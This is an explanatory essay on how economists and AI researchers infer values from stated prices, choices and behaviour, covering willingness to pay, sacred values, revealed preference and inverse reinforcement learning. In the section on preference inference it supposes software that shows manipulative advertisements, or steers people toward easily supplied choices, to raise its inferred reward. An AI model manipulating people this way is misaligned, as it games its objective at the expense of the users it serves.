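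Sagoff next claims that a citizen's view of what is right is a judgement backed by reasons, while a consumer's taste needs none. Someone who prefers vanilla to chocolate doesn't have to defend this, but someone who says that the valley should stay wild can expect others to ask why. The main difficulty with this claim is that many political opinions have poor reasons or none. Baron, in *Value Analysis of Political Behavior*, describes "moralistic goals", which people try to impose on others regardless of those others' true interests. He thinks they may be prominent in voting because a vote does so little for the voter's own interests. This is a good reason not to defer to citizens' opinions, but they still differ from tastes like a liking for vanilla, because we can criticise an opinion for resting on a false belief.

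The last step in the argument is that we should assess judgements by their reasons, not by what people would pay to see them prevail. If two historians disagree about what caused a war, nobody asks which of them would pay more to be right. Similarly, if Carla opposes the death penalty and Ed supports it with a higher WTP, he might be richer or more determined, but his WTP is not evidence that he is right. Sagoff concludes that public debate should decide questions like this one.

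The best objection to this step is that public budgets force trade-offs anyway. A parliament that agrees that wetlands deserve protection must still decide how many to protect, and money spent on them can't be spent on cancer screening. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, add that if even one person puts an infinite value on a forest, the average value is infinite, whatever others say. If someone else puts an infinite value on human life, nobody can use the averages to choose between the two. Votes don't solve the problem either, because they give the same weight to people who hardly care and people who care a great deal.

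The objection shows that citizens can't ignore costs. But a parliament can debate and then decide to spend $60 million on wetlands and $40 million on screening, without adding up what individuals would pay for each. An economist could then calculate the price per hectare implied by the decision, but that price need not equal anyone's WTP. Sagoff's argument therefore still holds as an argument about how to make the decision, though he still needs to explain how citizens can use reasons to decide amounts as well as principles.

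### Three questions behind one sum

Even people who do name a sum may be answering as citizens, and an analyst can't tell this from the sum. Nyborg's model shows how much difference it can make. Suppose a project would raise the well-being of each person i by bᵢ, and one more dollar is worth λᵢ to that person. A respondent, j, who gives everyone's well-being equal weight could understand a question about WTP in three ways:

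| What the respondent asks | Answer for a small project |
|---|---|
| What is it worth to me? | bⱼ / λⱼ |
| What would it be right for each of us to pay? | Σbᵢ / Σλᵢ |
| What should I give if nobody else pays? | Σbᵢ / λⱼ |

The first answer is ordinary WTP. In the other two, the respondent adds up the benefits to everyone. If a town has 1,000 identical residents and the project is worth $2 to each, the answers are $2, $2 and $2,000. Norway then had 4.3 million people, so a personal value of a tenth of a cent a year would become $4,300.

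The third formula soon becomes inaccurate, because each dollar becomes harder to give up as the respondent's money runs out. Nyborg expects such people to offer about as much as they think they can afford. They may then offer the same sum for a larger project, which could also explain scope insensitivity.

David Schkade and John Payne recorded what people said while answering the question about birds drowning in oil ponds. About 41 percent mentioned that if everyone did their part, no household would have to give much. This group's answers averaged $33, compared with $99 for the whole sample, which implies about $145 for everyone else. One person who was short of money offered $1,000 a year and said this was about as much as they could afford. These answers fit the model, although people who think about sharing the cost might also differ from the rest in other ways.

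Adding up what people say they would pay can count some people's interests twice. Suppose cleaning a pond is worth $20 to Ivar and $30 to Tone, and a dollar is worth the same to both. Ivar answers as a consumer and says $20. Tone imagines that the decision depends on her alone, so she includes the benefit to Ivar and says $50. The total is $70, but the benefit is only $50. The economist Paul Milgrom proposed leaving altruistic values out of such totals, which would work here. But it would confuse someone whose answer takes other people's benefits into account without being any larger.

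The model may also explain why some people refuse to say how much money they would accept. If Tone thinks about everyone who would lose the pond, no payment to herself may seem enough to make up for their loss. Her WTA would then be infinite, although she is willing to trade one person's interests against another's and would pay only a limited sum to save the pond. Nyborg adds that Tone might see the question about her WTA as the offer of a bribe, and might then answer zero or end the interview.

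One remedy is to tell people which role to take, but Nyborg doubts that they could easily separate their personal interest in nature from their views about it. She also wouldn't want to train people to think more selfishly about the environment. The format of the question might also influence which role they take. The NOAA panel advised researchers to ask how people would vote, and many people think a voter should consider what is best for society.

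### Sympathy and commitment

In "Rational Fools" (1977), the economist Amartya Sen distinguishes two kinds of concern for others, sympathy and commitment. If hearing about torture makes someone feel sick, their concern is sympathy, and stopping the torture would make them better off. If hearing about it doesn't make them feel worse off, but they think torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, their concern is commitment. Someone who acts from commitment may choose an option they expect to be worse for them than another available option. Sen used this distinction to criticise economists who infer a person's welfare from their choices.

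Suppose two people each pay $200 to a campaign against torture. Lucia has been losing sleep over torture, and donating brings her relief worth at least $200 to her. Henrik isn't distressed but believes he has a duty to contribute, though he would rather have spent the money on a weekend away. If an analyst counts each payment as a $200 benefit to the giver, the figure is reasonable for Lucia but has the wrong sign for Henrik, because paying left him worse off.

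Henrik might have paid the $200 only to avoid feeling guilty. Nyborg agrees that living up to one's ethical views probably contributes to well-being, but this explanation requires that the contribution be worth $200 to Henrik. Suppose he could take a $5 pill that would stop him from ever feeling guilty about torture. If he only wanted peace of mind, he should take the pill and keep the other $195. If he would refuse it and pay the $200, he cares about the torture itself.

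In practice it can be hard to tell the two motives apart. In a 1992 experiment that Nyborg describes, Rebecca Boyce and her co-authors gave people a small Norfolk Island pine, a houseplant, and asked how much they would sell it back for. The average was $8.00. A second group, told that the experimenters would destroy any tree they bought back, asked for an average of $18.43, about three times the shop price. Some people in this group asked for much more, while others asked for no more than usual. We can't tell from their prices whether those who asked for more expected to feel bad about the tree or thought it wrong to let someone kill it for no reason.

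### Ways of valuing, and what friends don't sell

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) that people value things in different ways as well as to different degrees. We use a hammer, respect a colleague, admire a painting and love a child, and each way of valuing has its own standards of behaviour. We can swap a hammer for another that works equally well, but a parent who felt that way about a child would not love the child. On this view, a price suits things that we value for their use. Anderson objects that cost-benefit analysis treats everything this way and so leaves out the possibility that people value an endangered species as unique and irreplaceable.

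One reply is that institutions put prices on such things all the time. Museums insure their paintings, and courts award money for a death. Anderson can say that these sums compensate for a loss without implying that the painting or the person was replaceable. That answer is harder to give when a museum sells one painting to repair the roof over the others. Its directors may admire the painting as much as ever and still have to decide whether keeping it is worth leaving the roof unrepaired.

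In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz claims that refusing to trade a friendship for money is part of being a friend. If someone offers Nadia $50,000 to stop seeing her friend Salma, and Nadia asks for a week to think about it, she has already failed Salma to some extent. Nadia might refuse the offer but still move abroad for a job that pays $50,000 more, knowing that she and Salma will drift apart, and nobody would say that she had sold her friend. So her refusal doesn't necessarily show that the friendship is worth more than $50,000 to her, as an economist might conclude.

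The economist could answer that the two cases involve different goods, since taking the bribe would be a betrayal as well as a loss of company. That seems right, but it means that the friendship has no single price, because the amount Nadia would accept depends on what taking the money would mean.

Raz holds that friendship and money are incomparable, meaning that neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. This is different from saying that friendship has a very high or infinite value. If Nadia valued Salma's friendship at $10 million, it would rank above $50,000 and below $20 million. If its value to her were infinite, she would have to give up everything she owned for the smallest improvement in it.

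One test for incomparability is to improve one of the options slightly. Suppose Nadia can't decide between a career as a violinist and one as a surgeon. If the two were exactly equal in value, an extra $1,000 a year for playing the violin should make her prefer it. If she is still as torn as before, the careers may be incomparable, or she may not know enough about them to decide. In a survey, people who find two options incomparable and people who are unsure could both refuse to name a sum. An analyst who fills in a very large number for all of them would misrepresent those who think no number applies.

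### Outrage at the comparison

Raz's idea implies that merely considering certain trades is a kind of disloyalty. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues tested whether people react as though this were true. They call a value sacred if a community treats it as infinitely important and rules out weighing it against ordinary goods. A taboo trade-off sets a sacred value against money, and a tragic trade-off sets two sacred values against each other.

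In one experiment, 228 people read about Robert, a hospital administrator. In the taboo version, he could spend $1 million on a liver transplant to save Johnny, a five-year-old, or on equipment and salaries. In the tragic version, he had one liver and had to choose which of two dying boys would get it. In each version, he decided either quickly or after much thought. The table gives the participants' average outrage on a scale from 1 to 7.

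| Robert's choice | Quick decision | Long deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| Johnny or money: saves Johnny | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| Johnny or money: spends the money on the hospital | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| One boy or the other (average of both outcomes) | 4.37 | 3.18 |

In "The Psychology of the Unthinkable" (Tetlock et al., 2000), people read about Robert, a hospital administrator who could either pay for a liver transplant to save a boy named Johnny or spend the money on other hospital needs. When Robert saved Johnny, people were much angrier with him if he had thought about it for a long time than if he had decided at once. When he had to choose between saving Johnny and saving another boy, they were angrier if he decided quickly.

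Groups differ in what they consider taboo. Tetlock and colleagues also recruited students from political organisations and asked them about routine purchases, such as food or a lawyer's services, and about taboo sales, such as those of votes, organs and adoption rights. The taboo sales outraged liberals, conservatives and socialists, but hardly bothered the 12 libertarians. Reading about them also made liberals and conservatives more willing to volunteer for a campaign against auctioning adoption rights.

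The outrage also depends on how someone describes the choice. Hospital equipment saves lives too, so Robert's $1 million might have saved another child whom the story didn't mention. *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reports that people often accept a taboo trade-off when someone presents it as routine or tragic. People's anger at the choice is good evidence that they object to weighing a child against money, but weaker evidence that they would object to the policy if they knew who else the money could help.

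### How far absolute values bend

Baron and Leshner use the term protected values for those that people say they would not give up for any benefit. They suspected that people sometimes say this because they haven't thought of exceptions. In one experiment, 63 people considered eight actions, such as causing the extinction of a fish species, and said whether each could ever be acceptable. Some then tried to think of a benefit that would justify the action. The share of actions called unacceptable regardless of the benefits fell from 48 to 34 percent for actions they reconsidered, but barely changed, from 46 to 47 percent, for those they did not.

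Most protected values survived a search for exceptions. In 51 cases, someone first called an action unacceptable whatever the benefits, and then looked for an exception. They found none in 18 cases, found one and gave up the absolute claim in 17, and found one but kept the absolute claim in 16. People in the last group contradicted themselves, unless they meant that the exception would never arise in real life.

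In another experiment, people imagined they were the US president and had to cut one of two programmes, such as famine relief or the enforcement of civil rights laws. Even in cases where they had protected values for both, 66 percent of the time they didn't consider it immoral to sacrifice either one for the other. But in 23 percent of these cases they said such choices can always be avoided, compared with 12 percent when neither value was protected. This suggests that some people can treat several values as absolute because they don't expect them to conflict.

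These findings weaken the claim that many values are infinite, but not the claim that they have no price in money. Of the 33 exceptions people found to their protected values, 20 were trades of like for like, such as one species for several others, though an earlier part of the survey had described such trades and may have suggested them. Someone who would let one species die out to save ten has given up an absolute rule, but may still have no idea how many dollars a species is worth.

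Protected values may also concern people's actions more than the consequences. Baron and Leshner report that people with a protected value about forests tend to say they shouldn't buy shares in a company that destroys forests, even if their purchase would not affect any forest. They also tend to say that destroying a small forest is as bad as destroying a large one, although *Are Morally Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of Their Choices?* replicated this indifference to quantity with only one of two ways of asking. If people object to taking part in the destruction, asking them what each hectare is worth doesn't measure what they care about.

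### When adding money makes an offer worse

Most of these experiments used American students or internet volunteers, who had little at stake. Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, surveyed people for whom the choices were real political issues: 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees, and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. All opposed the compromises they were asked about, and some held that no benefit to their people could ever justify them. Among the settlers, 46 percent held this view about giving up land.

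Each participant responded to one of three randomly assigned versions of a hypothetical peace deal. In the basic version of one set for settlers, Israel would give up 99 percent of the West Bank in return for peace and a two-state solution. The second version added $1 billion a year from the United States for 100 years. In the third, Palestinians would also give up their claim to a right of return, which they hold sacred.

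The extra benefit reduced anger and support for violent opposition among people without an absolute view, as an economist would expect, but increased both among people with one. This pattern appeared among settlers and students, and refugees with an absolute view reacted the same way. In two of the six deals, the added benefit was a life free from violence rather than money. The researchers measured feelings and expected support for violence, not behavior, so the results don't show how anyone would respond to a real treaty.

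The results are a serious problem for anyone trying to find out what such people would accept, because the usual method is to raise the offer until the person says yes. If each increase makes the deal more offensive, it also makes agreement less likely. The analyst also can't treat the refusal as an ordinary high WTA, because a high WTA still implies that more money makes a deal better.

Yet people with absolute views did respond to some changes in the deal. When the other side gave up something it held sacred, the odds that students felt intense anger and disgust fell by about half, and the odds that settlers strongly supported a violent response fell by three quarters. The concessions did not seem to make participants more confident that the deal would succeed. In an interview that Ginges and colleagues quote, Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas spokesman, said that talks about the right of return could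 begin once Israel apologised for the Palestinians' tragedy in 1948.

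## What a choice shows about a preference, and what it leaves open

When people refuse to name a price, or name one that depends on the wording of the question, an analyst can instead observe what they choose. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed basing the theory of demand on observed choices, though for a different reason. According to *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024), economists widely believed that nobody could measure utility, and Samuelson wanted to do without it. He asked what rules a consumer's purchases must follow if the consumer has a stable ranking of goods. Anyone could then check whether purchases follow those rules from prices and quantities alone.

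### Two weeks of shopping

Suppose Petra and Samir each spend $20 a week on bread and eggs. In the first week a loaf costs $1 and a box of eggs costs $2. In the second week a loaf costs $2 and a box of eggs costs $1.

| | Week 1 basket | Week 2 basket | Week 2 basket at week 1 prices | Week 1 basket at week 2 prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petra | 12 loaves, 4 boxes | 7 loaves, 6 boxes | $19 | $28 |
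| Samir | 4 loaves, 8 boxes | 8 loaves, 4 boxes | $16 | $16 |

In week 1 Petra could have bought her week 2 basket for $19, but she spent $20 on a different one, so she seems to prefer the week 1 basket. Her purchase in week 2 doesn't contradict this, because the week 1 basket would then have cost $28. Samir's purchases do conflict, because in each week he could have bought the other week's basket and had $4 left over. If he always prefers more food to less, no fixed ranking of baskets would lead him to buy both. Samuelson's condition, now called the weak axiom of revealed preference, rules out pairs of purchases like Samir's.

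With more than two goods, someone's purchases could imply that they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, although no two purchases conflict directly. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker extended the condition to chains of any length, and showed that it then captures everything a stable ranking implies about demand. Samuelson and Houthakker assumed that an economist could observe what a consumer would buy at every possible set of prices. Sydney Afriat considered the short list of purchases that an economist is more likely to have. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) states his 1967 theorem that the purchases fit a consumer who maximises a continuous and increasing utility function if and only if they contain no cycle in which at least one preference is strict.

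Afriat also showed how to construct such a function. For each purchase t, we look for a utility level Uₜ and a positive number λₜ, which plays the role of the marginal utility of money. For every other purchase s, these must satisfy

Uₛ ≤ Uₜ + λₜ × (cost of basket s at the prices of t − amount spent on t)

For Petra this gives U₂ ≤ U₁ − λ₁ and U₁ ≤ U₂ + 8λ₂. If we set both λs to 1 and U₂ to 0, U₁ can be anything from 1 to 8. For Samir it gives U₂ ≤ U₁ − 4λ₁ and U₁ ≤ U₂ − 4λ₂, so each basket would have to be worth less than the other, which is impossible.

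Samir may still have behaved sensibly. The test assumes that his tastes stayed the same, but he might have had guests who wanted omelettes in the first week. Petra's success is only weak evidence that she has a stable ranking, because someone who divided the $20 between bread and eggs at random would pass eight times out of nine.

### A ranking without distances

Petra's purchases are consistent with a utility gap of either 1 or 8 between her two baskets. More purchases would tell us more about how she ranks other baskets, but no number of them would show how much better she thinks one basket is than another. Daniel Hausman (2023) notes in *Subjective total comparative evaluations* that any order-preserving transformation of a utility function represents the same ranking equally well. Petra's choices among sure things are therefore ordinal data, even if they are perfectly consistent and an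 economist has recorded them all.

Ines has $20,000 and would pay at most $9 for a pot of tea, so she is indifferent between having the tea with $19,991 and having no tea with $20,000. This shows how she ranks combinations of tea and money. To infer from the $9 how strongly she wants the tea, we must assume something about what a dollar is worth to her, and we can't check that assumption from her purchases. We can't even use them to test the common assumption that each extra unit of a good adds no more utility than the one before, because any finite list of purchases that fits an increasing utility function also fits one with that property.

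### What Romeo believed

Samuelson's method also assumes that shoppers know what they are buying. Decancq, in *Taking Preferences Seriously*, quotes a counterexample from a 2012 book by Hausman. Romeo finds Juliet in her family's tomb, thinks she is dead, and poisons himself. But Juliet is alive, so his real options are to die or to elope with her, and he chooses to die. If his choice revealed his preference between those options, he would prefer death to a life with Juliet.

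People with opposite preferences can also make the same choice. In an example Hausman takes from the philosopher Francesco Guala, Vincent and Tony both eat at Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent prefers it to Pizza Vesuvio, while Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio but wrongly believes it is closed. An observer who saw only where they ate would attribute the same preference to both, and would be surprised when Tony changed restaurants the following week.

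Decancq, an economist, wonders how much this matters in practice, because most empirical work deals with situations in which beliefs are fixed. That is reasonable for bread and eggs, but less convincing for risks and unfamiliar products, such as the water filter in Ghana, where a mother's bid reflected what she thought the filter would do as well as how much she cared about her child's health. If Hana turns down flood insurance, she may think a flood is unlikely or may not mind much if one comes. In expected utility theory, her decision depends on the probability of a flood multiplied by the utility she would lose. A 1 percent chance of losing 200 units and a 4 percent chance of losing 50 both come to 2, so she would make the same decision about full insurance in either case.

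### When the menu changes the choice

Choices can also depend on what else is available. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dinner guest, Erna, who politely declines the last apple in the fruit basket but would have taken it if the basket had also held an orange. In another case, a visitor stays when a friend offers tea, but leaves on the next visit when the friend offers tea or cocaine. Both people break a standard rule of consistent choice, that removing an option nobody picked should not change the choice. Yet both behave sensibly, because Erna doesn't want to take the last piece of fruit and the visitor has learned something about the friend.

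Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concludes that we cannot tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as a person's objectives, values or norms. An economist could remove the conflict between Erna's choices by treating "taking the last fruit" and "taking an apple and leaving an orange" as different options. But if any difference in circumstances creates a new option, no two choices can conflict. Samir's eggs in week 1 would be a different good from his eggs in week 2, so his purchases would pass the test but would be useless for predicting what he will buy in week 3. The economist therefore has to decide which differences matter, and we can call Erna's choices consistent only because we understand why someone would leave the last apple.

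The options people are given can affect them without affecting what they choose. Suppose Erna always declines the last apple but hates being put in that position. She would behave the same way as a guest who declines it without minding. Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Choices, Situations, and Happiness*, argue that an economist who knew every choice a perfectly rational person would make still couldn't tell from those choices alone which circumstances are better for that person. Economists also need further assumptions or other data, such as measures of happiness.

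### Thoma's defence of revealed preference

The philosopher Johanna Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts that economists need to know something about people's beliefs, but denies that this defeats the theory. On her view, when economists say that someone prefers A to B, they mean only that the person does or would choose A over B. Psychologists disagree about how habit, impulse, duty and calculation lead people to act, but an economist who treats preferences as patterns of choice doesn't have to settle those questions. The theory then also applies to rats and pigeons, as she points out in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (2021).

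Thoma gives the example of a woman who drinks coffee because she likes the taste, but drinks tea before an important meeting to keep calm. To give her a consistent ranking, an economist has to describe the options in detail, for example as "coffee on a morning without a meeting". Few people form attitudes towards options that specific. Thoma thinks it is more plausible that the woman's choices follow a pattern than that she has a mental state corresponding to each detailed preference.

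Thoma concedes that the economist must describe the options as the person sees them. As they saw it, Romeo chose between death and life without Juliet, and Tony chose Bella Napoli over going hungry or eating somewhere else. She calls this a limited mentalism. According to Beck, it requires that a description of the options agree with what the person believes about them and include any feature that would change their choice if they believed it was present.

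Hausman objects that Tony and Vincent then make different choices even though they do exactly the same thing, so nobody can observe what either of them chose. To find out, an economist needs evidence about their beliefs, and that evidence depends on assumptions about what they want. Beck objects to the second part. A meeting affects the woman's choice because she cares about staying calm, so an economist who includes the meeting in the description is using information about her motives without calling it that.

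Thoma has a good answer to Beck. An economist can discover that meetings make a difference by comparing mornings with and without them, and doesn't need to know why. That may be enough for someone who wants to forecast coffee sales. But this method works only for features that varied across the observations. If the economist had seen the woman only on mornings without meetings, "she prefers coffee to tea" would fit every observation but fail on the first morning with a meeting. Hausman's objection is harder to answer for anyone who wants to learn what people value, because Thoma agrees that a person's behavior alone doesn't establish what they chose.

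### Reading goals from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning extends this kind of inference from purchases to behaviour in general. An algorithm takes an agent's observed policy, which is what the agent does in each situation, and searches for a reward function that would explain it. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation.

Many reward functions fit even if the agent never makes a mistake. Suppose Yusuf drives home along a river rather than down the high street. Here are two explanations, with a reward for each half of the journey:

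| | River route | High street | Yusuf takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| He likes driving along the river | 1 + 5 = 6 | 2 + 2 = 4 | the river route |
| He likes reaching the river but not driving along it | 11 − 5 = 6 | 2 + 2 = 4 | the river route |

The totals are the same, so we can't tell from his usual drive which explanation is correct. But if he had to stop halfway, he would choose the high street under the first explanation (2 against 1) and the river under the second (11 against 2).

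The second explanation adds 10 points when Yusuf reaches the river and takes them away as he drives on. Computer scientists call a number attached to a place or situation in this way a potential. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives a theorem that behaviour in a fixed environment determines a reward function except for the choice of potential. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this to continuous ranges of situations and actions, and adds that behaviour doesn't determine the rewards for actions the agent never takes.

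Both results assume that the agent chooses better actions more often according to a known formula. This lets us infer how strong a preference is, since someone who often takes the worse of two actions must see little difference between them. The assumption itself can't be inferred from the behaviour. Econometricians usually remove the remaining ambiguity by fixing the reward for one action, such as staying put, in every situation. Another way is to observe the agent in different environments, as with Yusuf's interrupted drive.

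### Goals and errors

Many of the mistakes people make are systematic. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could learn about a person's goals without knowing how rational the person is. They model the person as a reward function, R, and a planner, p, which turns any reward function into behaviour and includes all of the person's skills, habits and biases. The observer sees only the policy, π = p(R). To give the observer the best possible chance, they assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

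Suppose Greta always takes the stairs when she could take the lift. At least three explanations fit:

| Greta's goal | How she chooses | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| To take the stairs | does whatever best serves her goal | takes the stairs |
| To avoid the stairs | does whatever worst serves her goal | takes the stairs |
| None | follows fixed habits | takes the stairs |

We can construct the same three explanations for any behaviour. First, we give a reward of 1 to whatever the person does in each situation and 0 to everything else, so an agent that always takes the action with the highest reward behaves exactly like the person. Second, we reverse the sign of every reward and have the agent take the action with the lowest reward. The two reversals cancel out, so the behaviour is the same. Third, we set every reward to 0 and use a planner that produces the person's behaviour whatever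 the reward function is. Because this planner ignores the reward function, it can be combined with any goal, so behaviour alone can't rule out any goal.

An AI system that acts for Greta could therefore do great damage. Whatever it does, there is some goal that fits all of her behaviour and under which the loss is at least half the worst loss possible under any goal.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

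Scientists usually prefer the simplest theory that fits their data, but that rule doesn't let us dismiss a perfectly perverse Greta. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something, and show that a perverse Greta is not a needlessly complicated hypothesis.

Any program that describes a planner and a reward function can, with a short addition, apply one to the other and print the person's behaviour. The shortest description of the behaviour therefore can't be much longer than the shortest description of any pair that explains it. A few more lines of code turn a description of the behaviour into any of the three explanations we gave for Greta, so those explanations are about as short as an explanation can be. The true pair also has a mirror image, with the opposite goal and a planner that pursues the opposite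 of whatever goal it receives. Writing it takes little more than two extra minus signs, so simplicity hardly favours what a person wants over the exact opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair is probably much more complex than the three degenerate ones, because it has to include details of human error, such as why arbitrary digits from a social security number seem to affect bids for chocolate more than bids for wine. Even if this conjecture is wrong, an observer who prefers short explanations still can't tell the true goal from its opposite.

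The length of a program depends on the programming language, so someone could design a language in which the true pair takes up a single character, but only if they already knew which pair was true. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem either. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex would exclude the three simple pairs, but it would still allow mixtures, such as a Greta who follows habits on weekdays and goals at weekends.

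We may still be able to know what Greta wants. People judge one another's goals and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about goals and rationality that people didn't learn from observing behaviour. Revealed preference theory relies on one too, since Petra's purchases show how she ranks baskets only if she buys what she prefers.

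### Assuming something about mistakes

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that people mostly choose well and that their errors are random. This works for an occasional slip but not for a mistake that someone makes every day. Suppose a cigarette gives Pavel 4 units of pleasure tonight and causes him 6 units of discomfort tomorrow. He gives tomorrow only half its proper weight, so he counts the discomfort as 3 and smokes. An algorithm that treats his errors as random will infer from his nightly smoking that the discomfort is less than 4.

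Owain Evans and his co-authors developed methods that estimate certain biases, including this one, together with the person's preferences. Such a method might also use a decision Pavel makes on Monday about whether to smoke on Tuesday. Both the pleasure and the discomfort are then in the future, so he halves both, compares 2 with 3, and decides not to smoke. On Tuesday evening he changes his mind. The reversal is evidence that he gives the future too little weight, but only if a cigarette is worth the same to him on both days. If on Monday he underestimates how much he will enjoy it, the decision not to smoke might be the mistake.

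A system that infers people's preferences from their choices can also cause errors in the inference. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of software that shows people manipulative advertisements and then infers from the sales that they really like the products. More careful software might still have a reason to manipulate people. Suppose it assigns a small probability to the hypothesis that people truly want whatever they choose after being manipulated. If it can make them choose something extremely easy to provide, its expected reward may be higher than if it gave them what they wanted before.

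### Settling for a range

An observer can also report every goal that fits the choices, rather than a single answer. Suppose avoiding a busy road is worth v minutes of extra travel to each of two drivers. One takes a quiet route that is 10 minutes longer. If we assume that her choice is worse than the best one by the equivalent of at most 2 minutes, v must be at least 8. The other turns down a quiet route that is 15 minutes longer. If we assume that his choice is worse than the best one by at most 3 minutes, v can't be more than 18. Any value of v from 8 to 18 therefore fits both choices.

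*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) develops a general method of this kind for learning from several people or machines that perform a task imperfectly. For each demonstrator, the method keeps every reward function under which the demonstrator's behaviour is within a stated amount of the best possible. The paper proves that, when the imperfect behaviour comes close to the ideal, an observer can recover all the reward functions that would make an ideal demonstrator's behaviour optimal. It proves the same for cases where no demonstrator performs nearly perfectly, provided that the demonstrators' behaviour covers enough of the possibilities.

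This improves on methods that need a perfect example to copy, but the limits on error have to come from outside the data. If the first driver's choice could leave her up to 10 minutes worse off, instead of 2, v could be as low as 0, and her route doesn't show which limit is right. Measuring v in minutes also assumes that drivers want shorter journeys. Without some assumption like this, an observer could never rule out that drivers want nothing at all, because if they wanted nothing, no choice would be a mistake and every limit would hold.

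### Looking beyond the behaviour

Other kinds of evidence can sometimes separate goals that lead to the same behaviour. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house, kings over tens. She loses only if Bob has the other two tens, which is unlikely, though he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, which is consistent with two goals that are exact opposites in this hand. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens.

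If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code to see whether she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50 percent, or estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50 percent. We would still have to be sure that a variable labelled as her chance of winning represented that. For a human Alice, we would need to know what her brain activity represents, which is much harder to establish.

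We could also watch Alice play a hand in which she knows Bob's cards, or ask her what she wanted. Her answer is only more behaviour, and a perfectly perverse Alice would lie about her goal. Hausman similarly argues that to infer Amy's beliefs from what she says, we have to assume she is trying to tell the truth. But this assumption is different from the ones we need to interpret a bet. If Alice tells a friend the next day that she was hoping to win the pot, anyone who still thinks she wanted Bob to win must explain why she would mislead the friend as well.

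## When words and choices conflict, which of them counts

People's words and behaviour often support different conclusions about what matters to them. Suppose Tessa tells her sister that she wants to spend less time on her phone, then spends two hours that evening watching short videos. Software would offer her more videos if it learned from her behaviour and fewer if it learned from her words. Researchers could test which source better predicts what she does tomorrow, but the result wouldn't settle which one to follow when acting on her behalf.

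Some economists would follow Tessa's choice, and other people would follow what she says after thinking it over. Behavioural economists, who study how people depart from standard models of rational choice, often try to work out what she would choose if she made no mistakes. Some of their critics doubt that such a choice always exists.

### Deferring to choices

Tessa gave up two hours to watch the videos, whereas she could make the remark to her sister without giving anything up. She also knows things an observer doesn't, such as how tired she was that evening and how much the videos made her laugh. Anyone who overrules her may only be replacing her tastes with their own.

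The economist Douglas Bernheim adds that attempts to measure well-being directly, or to infer it from choices, run into serious conceptual difficulties. He prefers to define welfare in terms of choice itself. On this view, we should respect a choice because the person made it, not because it is evidence of something else, such as happiness.

The main objection to relying on choices is that people often choose things that do them little good. Sunstein (2026), in *Miswanting*, lists several reasons. People may not know that a new car will hardly affect their happiness. They give in to temptation, expect too much of a purchase or overlook a hidden fee. He thinks the deepest problem may be that desires adapt to circumstances. People who have always breathed dirty air may offer little for clean air because they are used to the pollution, or because it is unpleasant to believe they are in danger.

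This objection is serious for anyone whose reason for respecting choices is that they usually make people's lives better. It has less force against Bernheim's view, but that view has to deal with people whose own choices conflict. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes an experiment in which workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. For the same delivery time, workers who chose in the late afternoon, when most were hungrier, were more likely to pick something unhealthy than workers who chose after lunch. If the same worker would choose an apple at two o'clock and a Mars bar at five, deferring to the worker's choices doesn't tell us which snack to deliver.

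### Deferring to considered statements

A statement can reflect things that a single choice leaves out. Two hours of videos may be a reasonable way to relax on any one evening, and Tessa may only notice what she is giving up when she thinks about a whole year of such evenings. She can also talk about options that nobody has offered her, such as living in a town where people rarely look at their phones. A smoker who says "I wish I didn't want this" tells us that the desire is unwelcome, which no purchase of cigarettes could show.

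But people can say what sounds respectable, as they often do when they overstate what they would pay for a good cause. Even honest and careful statements depend on context. Infante and colleagues mention research by David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman that found that people judging their satisfaction with life give too much weight to whatever they are thinking about at the time. So a survey about screen time could make it seem more important to Tessa than it does the rest of the week.

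Calm reflection can also mislead. On a quiet Sunday morning, Tessa may not remember how much she needs a distraction after a hard day at work. Bernheim and Rangel point out in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008) that people might appreciate their needs best when those needs are immediate and concrete. If so, her choice on Wednesday evening is better informed than her statement on Sunday.

### Choosing against one's own happiness

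One way to examine such conflicts is to ask people both what they would choose and what they think would make them happier. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues did this with imaginary decisions in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* (2012). One decision was between two jobs. The first paid $80,000 a year and allowed about 7.5 hours of sleep a night, while the second paid $140,000 but had unusual hours and allowed only about 6.

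The two answers usually agreed, but the differences were systematic. Some people, for example, said they would take the better-paid job while expecting to be happier in the other. Benjamin and colleagues found that expected effects on people's sense of purpose, control over their lives, family's happiness and social status helped explain their choices, even after accounting for expected happiness. Someone who takes the $140,000 job to pay for a child's education hasn't necessarily made a mistake. The choices were hypothetical, though, so the study compares two kinds of statement.

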